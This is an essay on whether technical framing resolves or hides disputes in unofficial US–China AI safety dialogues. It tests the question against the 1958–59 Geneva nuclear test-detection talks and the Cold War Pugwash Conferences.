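# Does Technical Framing Settle or Hide Disagreement in AI Dialogues Between Scientists of Rival States?

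## The two claims and how to test them

Scientists from rival states sometimes meet without their governments to discuss dangers that threaten both sides. Physicists did this over nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and in recent years computer scientists have done it over advanced artificial intelligence, where the most important rivals are the United States and China. The two governments held official talks on AI in May 2024 and then went more than two years without another round, according to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. During that gap, Chinese and Western scientists kept signing joint statements about the risks of advanced AI through a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

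Diplomats call such a meeting a track II dialogue, an unofficial meeting of people from rival states or groups who speak for themselves and not for their governments. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) note in *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organizers, that participants can still have close government contacts as long as everyone understands that they speak in a personal capacity. They expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties than American ones, as Soviet scientists did at Cold War meetings.

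Organizers often keep the talk technical. Guest and colleagues advise them to steer participants toward questions they can agree on, such as how to make an AI system do what its designers intend, even if agreement on US–China relations is harder. They also suggest de-emphasizing military uses of AI, because people tend to see one side's gain in national security as the other's loss. This is technical framing, which means presenting a question as one that evidence and expertise can answer, and keeping questions of interest and power off the agenda. Governments ask for it too. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies center at Tsinghua University, writes that Beijing has consistently wanted technical rather than politicized talks, and in the same article attributes the main obstacles to cooperation to politics.

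The shared-norms claim is that scientists from rival states agree where diplomats cannot because they accept the same standards of evidence. The hidden-conflict claim is that they agree because technical language hides disputes over power, sovereignty and development rights, or leaves them unaddressed. Development rights are a state's claims to use a technology for its own growth, including access to what others already have. The joint AI statements fit either claim. They also fit a more mundane explanation, that scientists can sign freely because their signatures commit nobody.

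### Why scientists might agree where diplomats cannot

The usual starting point for the shared-norms claim is the political scientist Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Haas describes epistemic communities, networks of experts whom governments consult and who share causal beliefs, tests of validity, a policy aim and moral principles. These principles give the members their reason to act.

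His mechanism starts when a government meets a problem it does not understand, often after a shock, and cannot tell which policy would serve its interest. It turns to experts to explain the causes, and officials use that explanation to work out where the government's interest lies. Some of the experts take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their view outlasts the crisis. If the experts in two rival states belong to the same network, both governments hear the same account of the problem, and their policies can converge with little bargaining.

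The mechanism depends largely on common tests of evidence, since scientists in Beijing and Boston accept a measurement for the same reasons. It also depends on loyalty to the group. Haas argued that members draw moral support from one another, that the network makes it harder for them to recant, and that their shared beliefs offset the pressure to tell superiors what they want to hear. The mechanism also needs questions with checkable answers. Haas held that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if findings undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. That can only happen on questions where a finding could count against someone's belief. Whether a given AI model can evade a given monitor is such a question, but how much of the world's computing power China ought to have is not.

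Members of a profession share methods and often a body of knowledge, but in Haas's scheme they lack the common moral commitments and policy aim of an epistemic community. Machine-learning researchers therefore do not form an epistemic community merely because they read the same papers. Members of an epistemic community need not agree about everything, however. The American arms-control experts that Adler (1992) studied in *The emergence of cooperation* were several factions with some common ground and common opponents, but they played a key part in creating a shared international understanding of nuclear arms control.

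Haas was more cautious than some of the people who now cite him. He wrote that policy choices remain highly political in who gets what, and that politics tends to decide when the evidence is ambiguous and experts disagree. Earlier research had found that governments were no more willing to give up autonomy in technical fields than in security, and became less willing to coordinate once they noticed the political drawbacks. A contributor to the same journal issue, who studied the economic settlement after the Second World War, found that experts agreed only in areas that were not politically contested. If Haas is right, experts have the most influence before governments know what they stand to lose. That would be a problem for AI dialogues, because both governments already have firm views on some parts of the subject, including advanced chips.

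### How a technical question can carry a political one

The hidden-conflict claim comes largely from anthropologists who studied foreign aid and rural development. In *The Will to Improve*, Li (2007) examined about two centuries of schemes to better the lives of Indonesians. Planners repeatedly marked off a field, gathered information about what lay inside it, and devised techniques to change it, a practice Li called "rendering technical". The solutions they had on hand shaped the problems they found. In *Development, rendering technical, and practices of assemblage*, Li writes that they left out the processes that make people poor and so focused on the conduct of the poor.

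Li built on James Ferguson's *The Anti-Politics Machine*, a study of development projects in Lesotho. As Li quotes him, Ferguson argued that the aid apparatus recast political questions about land, resources, jobs and wages as technical problems that a development project could solve.

One of Li's own experiences illustrates this. In the early 1990s a development agency hired her to report on land tenure in a highland area where a program was encouraging hillside farmers to plant cacao. The program was unremarkable as an agricultural measure, but the new crop gave wealthier people on the coast an opening to seize hillside land, on the grounds that they could use it efficiently and the hill farmers could not. When Li reported this, the project directors began helping the farmers document their legal rights. The governor of Central Sulawesi saw a threat to the status quo and issued an edict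 declaring that the province contained no customary land. Officials were still using the edict to justify dispossession when Li published her book.

The story supports the hidden-conflict claim, since land rights decided who would gain from cacao and the original program left them out. But it also weakens the case for simply having organizers raise the politics openly, because the farmers ended up in a worse position after someone did. Li describes most of this narrowing as a routine result of training experts to frame problems that they can solve, and treats the deliberate use of programs to contain a challenge as a separate matter. The same narrowing could therefore happen at an AI dialogue without anyone intending to hide anything.

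Haas, arguing from the other side, made a similar point. He quoted the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called defining the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power", and observed that experts can narrow the options officials consider by ruling some out on causal grounds. Suppose a dialogue recommends outside inspection for every AI system trained with more than a certain amount of computing. Even if the participants choose this seemingly technical threshold on sound safety grounds, they are also deciding who bears the burden of inspection. If one country has huge data centers and its rival has small ones, a high threshold burdens only the first, while a low one covers both and weighs most on whichever has the smaller firms.

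Categories can have the same effect. Xiao proposes that Washington and Beijing start with the misuse of AI by non-state actors, as the clearest opening for early cooperation. That category covers terrorists and criminals but, read literally, leaves out what the two states' own armed forces and intelligence services do with AI. Xiao does include in it a voluntary list of unacceptable cyber activities, which would presumably restrain states as well. The choice of participants can matter in the same way. The political scientist Littoz-Monnet argues that deciding which forms of knowledge count as expertise is deeply political. Guest and colleagues envision dialogues mainly among people with a technical background in AI. A trade lawyer or a development economist would probably have asked about chips early on.

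This line of criticism is hard to test because it can explain any result. Critics can say that scientists who agree have hidden the politics and that scientists who fall out have failed to hide it. *Rendering Politics Legible in Development* (Venugopal 2022) describes a once radical critique that the development mainstream now widely accepts. To test it in a particular case, critics have to name the dispute that the technical wording covered and show that the dispute came back. They also have to allow for the opposite effect. Haas pointed out that experts sometimes show officials who would win and who would lose from a measure, as they did over the ban on chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer.

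### Settled, set aside or masked

To depoliticize a question is to take it out of political dispute. People can do that by settling it, setting it aside or hiding it, and much of the argument over the two claims comes from using "depoliticize" for all three.

On the first morning, the two delegations disagree about whether a popular AI model can teach a novice to make a nerve agent. They design a test together, each runs it, the results match, and the side that was wrong changes its mind. This disagreement is settled, meaning that it ends because the sides now hold the same view of the facts or of what to do.

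A set-aside disagreement is one that the participants know of and choose not to discuss for now. For example, someone might mention that one government has banned chip exports to the other. Everyone knows about the ban and several people are angry about it, but they agree when the chair suggests leaving it for another occasion.

On the last evening they sign a statement calling for "effective human control" of powerful AI systems. One delegation takes this to mean that a state agency can switch any system off, while the other takes it to mean that the company's engineers can, and neither asks what the other means. The disagreement remains, but it is masked by wording that both sides accept and read differently. A method can also mask a disagreement when its political effect goes unstated, as with the computing threshold above.

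Outsiders cannot easily tell set-aside disagreements from masked ones, because the difference depends on what the participants knew. Guest and colleagues recommend keeping confidential who said what, and suggest that organizers consider publishing a summary afterward. There are good reasons for both, but someone who has only the summary cannot tell whether the scientists shelved a subject or never raised it. A set-aside disagreement can also become a masked one when the text reaches someone who does not know what its drafters left out, such as an official who picks it up two years later.

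### The case for partial agreement

None of this makes incomplete agreement bad. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long defended what he calls incompletely theorized agreements, in which people agree on something without settling the deeper question behind it. Two judges may agree that a police search was unlawful, one because she values privacy and the other because he distrusts the police. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) distinguishes two kinds. People can agree on an abstract formula, such as freedom of speech, while differing over what it requires, or agree on a particular doctrine or practice while differing over why it is right.

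ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, applied this idea to AI, drawing on a 2019 workshop with scholars from Britain, mainland China, Hong Kong and Japan. They argue that some of the mistrust between East and West comes from misunderstanding. For instance, Western commentators often assume that China cares little about data privacy, yet in November 2019 its Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps for privacy failures. Widely reported American figures for Chinese public spending on AI research may have been wrong by a factor of ten. Evidence can correct errors like these, which gives the shared-norms claim some support.

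Where real differences of value remain, ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues look for what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which groups support the same norm for different reasons. Their example is human rights, which Western and Buddhist thinkers have defended from very different ideas of the person. They consider the objections that norms reached this way may be too thin to mean anything and may be fragile. They answer that a norm with several independent justifications is sturdier than a norm with only one. They grant that this fails if one culture uses practical arguments to force its values on the others, or if the reasons on each side have little moral content.

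The answer seems right for agreement on particular practices, but it is much weaker for agreement on abstract formulas. Although the Beijing AI Principles of 2019 share much of their vocabulary with Western documents (privacy, dignity, autonomy, fairness), ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues themselves say that countries may interpret and rank the same principles differently in practice.

A larger gap is that overlapping consensus deals with differences of value, and many disputes between rival states are not about values. Two governments that want the same chips for the same purposes have no philosophical disagreement. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues rightly cite the treaty banning nuclear weapons as an agreement that did not need consensus on fundamentals, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Their discussion of autonomous weapons has a similar difficulty. China supported a ban on using such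 weapons in battle but not on developing or producing them, while the United States and Russia opposed a ban.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues leave a full treatment of power among states and companies outside the scope of their article and answer the worry with precedents, chiefly arms control and the ozone layer. Both come from the 1992 journal issue that Haas introduced. Three years later, Guest and colleagues make the same hopeful point about AI dialogues, citing ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues and one other paper. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) found that the idea had not developed much beyond the 1992 issue and that most of the research dealt narrowly with groups of scientists. The precedents may well be sound, but there are fewer of them than the citations suggest.

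### Four questions for any case

One test is to look at what the participants left off the agenda. It matters most whether they openly said what they were leaving out, and whether the outcome on the subject they discussed depends on the one they omitted. A short agenda doesn't prove concealment, since people who try to discuss everything cover it only superficially. Some bodies have a scope rule, which says what they may not discuss or recommend, and in those cases it also helps to find out who wrote the rule.

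It matters whom the participants answered to, because a scientist who must explain herself to a ministry or an employer argues differently from one who need not. Xiao worries that researchers who attend such meetings may find later travel or exchanges more difficult. Scientists who answer to nobody can agree more easily, but their agreement is less useful because it binds nobody. Xiao also describes a gap between the companies and universities that hold the expertise and the governments that hold the authority. Transfer, the passage of ideas from an unofficial dialogue into official decisions or public debate, has to cross that gap.

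One way to test for hidden disagreement is to check the agreed text for words that lack a number, a procedure or a named actor. Vagueness about reasons is often harmless, and Sunstein would call it useful. But when the text is vague about who must do what, and who checks, two sides can sign the same sentence and understand their obligations differently.

What happened when the agreement met a decision with winners and losers? This is the most telling of the four questions because the answer should differ depending on which claim is true. If the scientists settled their disagreement, they should still share the same view afterward, even if their governments refuse to act on it. If they masked it, each side will tend to cite the same text in support of opposite demands. A refusal by governments therefore does not by itself show that the scientists still disagreed. An agreement that was never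 tested by such a decision is weak evidence for either claim, however many people signed it.

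## Nuclear test detection: the experts' agreement of 1958 and its collapse

In August 1958, scientists from the two sides of the Cold War agreed on how to police a ban on nuclear weapons tests. Their governments had reached no arms control agreement in more than a decade of talks. By December 1959, several of the same scientists were accusing one another of distorting data. The 1958 agreement is a good test of the two claims because both governments had to act on it almost at once. Governments appointed the delegations, so this was not a track II dialogue, but the American scientists went to Geneva with hardly any instructions.

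The United States would not accept a test ban without a control system to catch cheats, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. In the spring of 1958 the Soviet Union, having just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop testing. The United States was about to start its own series and needed an answer, so President Eisenhower proposed that experts first study how to detect secret tests. According to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought the Soviets very unlikely to accept and expected a propaganda gain either way. The State Department sent Eisenhower's letter of 28 April without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission, the two agencies most opposed to a ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had objected that experts could not solve a political problem, but he accepted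 on 9 May, before anyone in Washington had decided what to do if the experts agreed.

### What each side meant by "technical"

The conference ran from 1 July to 21 August. Dulles told reporters beforehand that the American experts had a "purely scientific technical job" and that he did not anticipate "any need for political guidance". The American members were all scientists, and the diplomats who advised them were junior. The Soviet panel included Semen Tsarapkin, one of Moscow's leading diplomats. He never spoke in the formal sessions, but the other participants could see that he did much to decide the Eastern position.

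The Soviets wanted everyone to agree at the outset that a successful conference would mean an end to testing. The Western delegation refused because its agenda was technical. Scoville, who advised the delegation, describes in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* two days of maneuvering before the Soviets asked for a day's delay, evidently to get instructions, and gave way. To the Americans, then, "technical" meant that the conference's findings would commit nobody, while the Soviets thought the meeting was working out the means for a ban that would follow.

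The American approach was less purely technical than Dulles described. The administration picked its three scientists partly for their views on a ban. Ernest Lawrence opposed it, Robert Bacher mildly favored it, and the chairman, James Fisk, was considered neutral. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission had wanted Edward Teller, a physicist who fiercely opposed a ban, but met too much resistance. Jacobson and Stein point out that this balancing suggests officials knew the work would require judgments that a scientist's personal views could influence.

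The American experts also had at least one plainly political instruction. The control system had to cover mainland China, where the Soviets might otherwise test in secret. But the United States did not recognize the government in Beijing and would not let its scientists mention the country, so they had to ask for a "worldwide" system instead.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

A nuclear explosion in the air is fairly easy to detect because it sends out sound waves and a radio pulse and scatters radioactive debris. If the explosion is deep underground, the rock can trap the debris, leaving distant observers with only seismic waves to detect. Thousands of earthquakes also produce seismic waves every year.

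In 1958 the best clue to whether a tremor came from an explosion or an earthquake was the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outward on all sides, so every station should record a push first. In an earthquake the rock slips, and usually some stations record a push and others a pull. A clear pull therefore points to an earthquake. But the first movement is often small, and at a distant station it can disappear in the ground's constant trembling. The seismologist then sees only the next swing, which goes the other way, and may mistake an explosion for an earthquake. Stations therefore have to be close enough together for several of them to record the first movement clearly.

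Small explosions are the hardest to identify, partly because their signals are weak and partly because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. Scientists measure an explosion's size, or yield, in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). The Hiroshima bomb's yield was about 15 kilotons.

When the experts met, they had data from only one deep underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier in September 1957. Only two stations more than about 650 miles away had recorded it. The farther one was in Fairbanks, Alaska, where seismologists might not have noticed the signal if they hadn't known when to look. Radioactive debris was the only real proof of a test, and investigators needed more than two months to find any at Rainier, even though they knew the exact site.

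### How much cheating to risk

Yevgeny Fedorov, the geophysicist who led the Soviet panel, proposed a network of 100 to 110 control posts. The Western scientists estimated that it would identify 5 percent of underground explosions of one kiloton, half of those of five kilotons and 90 percent of those of 20. Two young American physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, then calculated that identifying 90 percent at one kiloton would take about 650 posts, many of them in the Soviet Union. On 5 August the British physicist William Penney presented a compromise that would work well only for explosions of about five kilotons or more, and six days later the two sides agreed to recommend it.

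The agreed network would have 160 to 170 posts on land, 15 to 20 of them in the Soviet Union, and about 10 ships, with some 30 specialists at each post. It would identify as natural about 90 percent of earthquakes with signals as strong as those from a five-kiloton explosion. It could not distinguish the remaining 20 to 100 earthquakes a year from explosions of about that size, so these would require on-site inspection. At one kiloton, the network could identify only a small share of earthquakes as natural.

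Seismologists could calculate how many posts each level of certainty required, but not which level was enough. That depended on what a country could gain from small secret tests and what chance of being caught would deter it. The answer mattered to weapons designers, who were then interested in small battlefield weapons. The agreed network would probably have missed experiments to develop a neutron bomb. Scientists had urged the administration to choose a threshold before the conference, but it had not done so. After Penney's presentation, Fisk tried desperately to find out whether Washington could accept the risk, but he got no assurance.

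Fisk also suggested that the report describe all three networks, with the strengths and weaknesses of each, which would have left governments to choose their own level of risk. Fedorov would accept only a single recommendation, which would bind the governments more tightly, and he got it. For the next three years diplomats treated 170 to 180 posts, counting the ships, as the fixed basis for their talks. At least on the American side, this episode fits well with Haas's view that experts have the most influence before governments know what they stand to lose.

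Some of the agreement was real. The Soviets at first claimed, based on theory, that listening posts could pick up the sound of an explosion at very long ranges. Scoville recalls that three Western scientists analyzed more than 200 observations from actual tests overnight and showed that the ranges were much shorter. After some argument, the Soviets accepted the Western text with minor changes. The shared-norms claim predicts this result. Scoville took it as a sign that Moscow wanted an agreement, and both explanations may be true. The later quarrels were about underground tests, not the range of acoustic detection.

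But secrecy limited what the scientists could share. Neither side would reveal how good its detection system was. When Fedorov tried to show off Soviet detection by listing 32 recent American tests in the Pacific, the Americans knew that they had attempted 32 but two had failed. They concluded that his list had not come from any of the methods under discussion. Perhaps the Soviets had been listening to American radio traffic.

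### Who may enter whose territory

The Western scientists wanted aircraft to collect debris because planes did it faster and more reliably than ground stations. The Soviets worried about spying and resisted for several weeks. The experts eventually compromised, agreeing that a country's own planes could make such flights over its territory, along routes fixed in advance and with foreign observers on board. The Western scientists recognized that this was a political matter and asked Washington to approve the exact wording, the only time they did so.

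The clause on inspections was much looser. It said that the international control body "can send an inspection group" to the site of a suspicious event that the control posts detected but the body could not identify. The experts did not specify who in the body would decide, how often inspections could take place, or whether the host country could refuse. The Western side had first proposed automatic inspection of any unexplained signal above a certain size, but it dropped the details because the Soviets objected and time and data were short. Scoville still thought the clause was perhaps the most important Soviet concession of the conference. Five months later, Soviet diplomats listed sending an inspection team among the decisions that would need the consent of all three nuclear powers (the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union), which would give the Soviet Union a veto over inspections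 on its own soil. This revived the dispute that the wording had masked, which supports the hidden-conflict claim.

The experts treated staffing differently, openly setting their disagreement aside. Fedorov proposed that each post have one or two controllers from the other side, but the Western scientists refused to discuss the number because they considered it political. The diplomats later made some progress on it, with the Soviets moving from two foreigners per post to four or five by early 1959.

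The two leaders also drew opposite conclusions from the report. On 22 August Eisenhower offered to negotiate on that basis and to suspend tests year by year, provided the inspection system was working and other disarmament talks made progress. A week later Khrushchev endorsed all of the experts' recommendations on control but claimed that they confirmed the Soviet view. He argued that science could already detect any explosion, so the demand for a working inspection system first was artificial.

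### New data

In the autumn of 1958, before the diplomats met, the United States set off more underground explosions in Nevada. Two of them, Logan at 5 kilotons and Blanca at 19, gave useful seismic records. American seismologists concluded that Rainier had a magnitude of 4.06, not 4.25, and that the first movement had to be three times as strong as the background, rather than twice, to be reliable. The change in magnitude was well within the margin of error of plus or minus 0.4. But because weaker earthquakes are so much more common, the Americans now expected at least ten times as many unidentifiable events at five kilotons and above, 200 to 1,000 a year instead of 20 to 100.

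On 5 January 1959 the American delegation gave these findings to the Soviets with no proposal for dealing with them because, according to Jacobson and Stein, State Department officials doubted that the agencies in Washington could agree on a reasonable one. The Western powers had recently proposed inspecting every unidentified event of five kilotons or more and a fifth of the smaller ones, which under the new estimates meant more than 1,500 inspections a year worldwide. Tsarapkin, by now the chief Soviet negotiator, refused to discuss the data. He said that the experts' report was the agreed basis for the talks and that new information would always turn up.

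The next discovery was worse for the control system. Teller had asked colleagues to think of ways to evade it, and Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that did much work for the US Air Force, found one. If a bomb goes off in the middle of a large enough underground cavity, the blast presses on the walls gently enough for the rock to spring back. In theory this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, so that a 300-kiloton explosion would look like a one-kiloton one. The physicist Hans Bethe, who supported a test ban, had presented a paper at the 1958 conference purporting to prove that such muffling would not work, but he now accepted that it could.

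### The meeting that split by nationality

Soviet, American and British scientists met again in Geneva in November and December 1959. In *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, Barth (1998) shows that the Soviets and the Americans disagreed about instruments, theories and the handling of data.

The Americans had recorded the Nevada tests with a Benioff seismograph. The Soviets replied that the 1958 report specified a different instrument, so the Benioff's readings were irrelevant. In the second week the two sides discovered that the English and Russian versions of the report differed on the specifications. The only American scientist at the 1958 conference who was fluent in Russian had left before the final texts were ready. The Americans then built a seismograph to the Soviet reading of the text and installed it in Oklahoma beside one like their own. A small earthquake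 occurred within eight hours, and the new instrument was clearly worse at showing the first movement. The Soviets did not change their position. In fairness to the Soviets, the Americans had designed, built and run the comparison by themselves.

The argument over data began with which stations to count. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko wanted to leave out two in southern California whose readings were unusually low, along with all those between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometers from the explosion, a zone where he considered the measurements unreliable. The Americans used every station. For Blanca the Soviets got an average magnitude of 5.1 and the Americans 4.8. Each side then fitted a formula linking an explosion's magnitude to its yield in kilotons:

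- American: magnitude = 3.65 + log(yield)
- Soviet: magnitude = 4.2 + ⅔ log(yield)

The two formulas agree at about 45 kilotons and differ more as explosions get smaller. At one kiloton the Soviet figure is higher by 0.55, so by the Soviet formula a small test would be stronger than many more of the world's earthquakes. In 1958 the experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now put the number at 25,000 and the Soviets at 3,000.

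No scientist broke with their own side over the Benioff seismograph, which the Americans defended and the Soviets attacked. Barth nevertheless finds no evidence in the official records that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments or that the Americans were instructed to emphasize disagreement. In his account, the science was uncertain enough for each side to reach, perhaps sincerely, the answer that suited its government. Jacobson and Stein are more critical of the Soviets, inferring from the delegation's conduct that it could not accept anything that made detection look more difficult than it had in 1958. They also think that political limits, possibly self-imposed, led the Americans to choose the cautious reading of the evidence.

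National loyalty doesn't explain everything, because the Americans disagreed about the ban itself. Bethe and Latter presented the cavity theory together, although Bethe wanted a ban and Latter opposed one. Bethe accepted the calculation despite wanting a ban, as a believer in shared scientific norms would expect. The Soviet response is less clear. Barth, working from the verbatim record, reports that the Soviets dismissed the theory as speculation. According to Jacobson and Stein, who interviewed many of the American participants, the Soviets admitted after some informal meetings that it was valid on paper, but said that nobody had shown it would work in practice. There was little evidence then that it would, so the two sides may have been closer on this point than they appeared in their speeches. They also signed a joint paper on better instruments and techniques, but they could not agree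 on the questions whose answers affected the number of inspections.

Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist on the American delegation, told Congress in April 1960 that seismologists had good counts of small earthquakes only for California and New Zealand. The uncertainty in extending those counts to the Soviet Union, he said, was considerably larger than the change that the new data had caused. He thought that Americans had probably exaggerated the issue. Many of the American scientists at the meeting had concluded that the number of inspections was essentially a political question, as the Soviets maintained. If they were right, the two delegations had spent weeks discussing seismic magnitudes when their real dispute on this subject was over how many foreigners could enter the Soviet Union and how much risk the United States would take. This supports the hidden-conflict claim more strongly than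 the split itself does, because scientists disagree about uncertain data even when governments are not involved.

### A quota and a sealed box

The Soviet scientist Fedorov had already suggested a way around the seismological dispute. Early in 1959 he told the British delegate David Ormsby-Gore in private that Moscow would find it hard to accept unlimited inspections, and suggested a fixed number each year, mentioning figures from about three to more than twenty. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan took the idea to Khrushchev that February. Under a quota, the two sides don't have to agree on how many events are suspicious. Each side chooses which events to inspect until it has used up its number, and a cheat cannot know which ones will be chosen. The political question stayed in the open because the sides had to negotiate the number.

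By 1962 the bargaining had stalled, and the Soviets had withdrawn their acceptance of any inspections. That September, three Americans and three Soviets signed a statement at a London meeting of the Pugwash Conferences, a series of unofficial gatherings of scientists from both blocs. They proposed sealed seismic stations, soon called "black boxes", that would record automatically. One signer, Riznichenko, had argued with the Americans over Blanca three years before. The six wrote that with enough of these boxes, an international commission would "need to request very few on-site inspections."

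By early December the Soviet government had already proposed black boxes at the official talks and named three sites for them. But "very few" did not specify a number, and the governments understood the proposal differently. The Soviets argued that the boxes made inspections unnecessary, while the Western powers said the boxes would only reduce the number of inspections. President Kennedy told Khrushchev that the American signers were private citizens and that none of them was a seismologist.

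On 19 December Khrushchev gave way on the principle and offered two or three inspections a year. The United States wanted eight to ten. Khrushchev believed that the Americans had already signaled that they would accept about three. His belief apparently came partly from talks between diplomats and partly from a private conversation in which Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had encouraged Fedorov, a friend from Pugwash, to get Moscow to accept a small number again. Wiesner had not meant to suggest three, but the two scientists' friendship, which had opened a channel between their governments, probably contributed to the misunderstanding. Khrushchev later said that he had persuaded his Council of Ministers to make the offer by telling them it would be enough, and that he felt betrayed when it was not.

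Further talks in January 1963 produced agreement on three sites for black boxes in each country, though the Americans wanted at least seven on Soviet soil. The Soviets insisted on fixing the number of inspections first, while the Americans wanted to know how inspectors would work. Jacobson and Stein suspect that the gap was much wider than the difference between three and eight inspections. They also doubt that the Senate would have ratified the comprehensive treaty the United States was proposing.

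In July 1963 the three powers agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They left out underground tests and continued to conduct them. This was a clear case of a set-aside disagreement, since the treaty's title listed the environments it covered. A treaty banning all tests did not open for signature until 1996.

### Did the report make negotiations possible?

Defenders of the 1958 conference can reply that the experts got the governments to negotiate, whatever happened to the numbers. Eisenhower had refused political talks until scientists agreed on a monitoring system. He proposed negotiations the day after the conference closed, and they opened on 31 October. All three powers soon stopped testing, and none resumed until the Soviet Union did in September 1961. By the end of 1959 the diplomats had agreed on a preamble, seventeen articles and an annex, more than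 any other arms control talks had produced since the war. The conference also changed some minds. Many in the American delegation had arrived suspecting that the Soviets planned to keep testing in secret, but Scoville reports that every Western representative who discussed this with him or his colleagues had dropped the idea by the end.

The reply is right about how the negotiations began. Public alarm over fallout was already pushing both governments toward talks, but only the Soviets had been willing to negotiate without the experts, so the experts' report removed an American obstacle. It did so partly because Washington had not thought through what agreement would mean. That oversight caused trouble in January 1959, when the new data looked to the Soviets like an American attempt to back out.

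The report is harder to credit with the 1963 treaty, which used none of the 170 control posts and provided for no inspections. Each country would watch for violations with its own equipment, which Fedorov had argued in the opening debate of 1958 would be enough for a ban on all tests. By 1963, fallout had reached its highest levels, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders, and neither side had much left to learn from tests in the air. The report may still have helped by starting the five years of talks in which the negotiators found out which tests they could ban without inspectors. Fisk's suggested version, with three networks side by side, might have taken longer to bring the diplomats together, but its figures could have been revised to fit new data without anyone seeming to break a promise.

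## The Pugwash Conferences and the ideal of the apolitical scientist

The experts who met in Geneva in 1958 and 1959 worked for their governments. The six scientists who proposed sealed seismic stations in 1962 made their proposal at one of the Pugwash Conferences, whose founders held that participants should speak for no government. The conferences are the best-known track II dialogue of the Cold War, and organizers of AI dialogues have used them as a model.

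The Pugwash Conferences grew out of a statement that the philosopher Bertrand Russell read in London on 9 July 1955. Albert Einstein and other eminent scientists had signed it. It warned that the hydrogen bomb endangered the human race and called on scientists to "assemble in conference". Russell and his colleagues planned to meet in New Delhi, but the Suez crisis made travel too uncertain. They accepted an offer from Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, to pay for a meeting at his lodge in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. By the official count, 22 scientists from ten countries came in July 1957, four of them from the Soviet Union.

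From that December a committee of five ran the conferences: Russell, the physicists Cecil Powell and Joseph Rotblat from Britain, the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch from the United States, and the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn from the Soviet Union. Scientists could attend only by the committee's invitation, often on a colleague's recommendation, and those invited one year might not be invited the next. Participants read one another's papers in advance, debated for three to five days in a good hotel, and agreed not to reveal who had said what. The committee set aside small rooms for private talks and arranged evening banquets and concerts. By 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least once.

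### "Representing nobody but ourselves"

Rotblat used that phrase in 1962 to describe how scientists came to the conferences. According to *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse 2020), the leaders made two claims about scientists. The first was that their training in weighing evidence gave them a common language. The second was that they could suspend their national and political loyalties, at least for the length of a discussion. The second claim goes further than Haas, who expected experts in different countries to share beliefs and aims but not to set aside their national loyalties.

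Kraft and Sachse find that national and ideological loyalties "proved impossible to relinquish" and that Pugwash participants regularly took positions along national and bloc lines, especially during crises. At Baden, near Vienna, in the summer of 1959, the sessions on the deadlocked test-ban talks became very heated, and the Americans and Soviets accused each other of bad faith. A few months later, the Geneva seismologists split by nationality. Rotblat blamed the trouble at Baden on poor organization and on differences in how the two countries handled reports of official negotiations.

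Kraft and Sachse think Pugwash's leaders knew that the claims were mostly unattainable, and that the claims served as myths Pugwash needed. The myths gave scientists a reason to come and something besides the state to be loyal to, and this "perhaps" preserved enough goodwill to keep them coming back in hostile periods.

The "perhaps" is needed because Kraft and Sachse also describe other things that could have kept the participants meeting after Baden. The early leaders were mostly physicists of about the same age who had made their careers in the 1930s, and some had known one another before the war. Rotblat and Rabinowitch both became close to Aleksandr Topchiev, a Soviet chemist who joined the committee. Such friendships could have survived a quarrel even if the scientists did not believe that science put them above it.

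The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who interviewed Soviet scientists and used Soviet archives for his book *Unarmed Forces* (1999), also doubts that scientists were special in this respect. In his closing commentary to Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020), he points to other groups that crossed the same divide. The Soviet editors of a communist journal in Prague, for instance, had no common scientific method to rely on, but they spent the early 1960s working with foreign communists whose ideas departed from Moscow's, and many of the editors later advised Mikhail Gorbachev.

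### Who counted as a scientist

Eaton had been inviting scholars to his lodge since 1955, and he regarded the scientists' meeting as part of his own series. He thought philosophers, historians and writers had as much to say about nuclear war as physicists did. Soon after the first conference he proposed a joint meeting with an international humanist organization. The committee kept its conferences separate and offered only to exchange a few delegates. In September 1959 Eaton asked its members to endorse Nikita Khrushchev's call for universal disarmament. Rabinowitch replied that the conferences could not bring scientists together if the conferences seemed to support either side.

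The American members had good reasons to distance themselves from Eaton. He had said on television in 1958 that US agencies spied on people more widely than the Gestapo had, and in 1960 he accepted the Lenin Peace Prize. The Ford Foundation had just refused the scientists a grant because it found Pugwash too political, and an association with Eaton could damage an American career. Rabinowitch also saw a conflict between two of the committee's aims. He wrote to Rotblat in 1959 that the scientists could ignore doubts about their respectability when rousing public opinion, but needed the trust of the "establishments" to carry messages between governments. He thought carrying messages was much more important.

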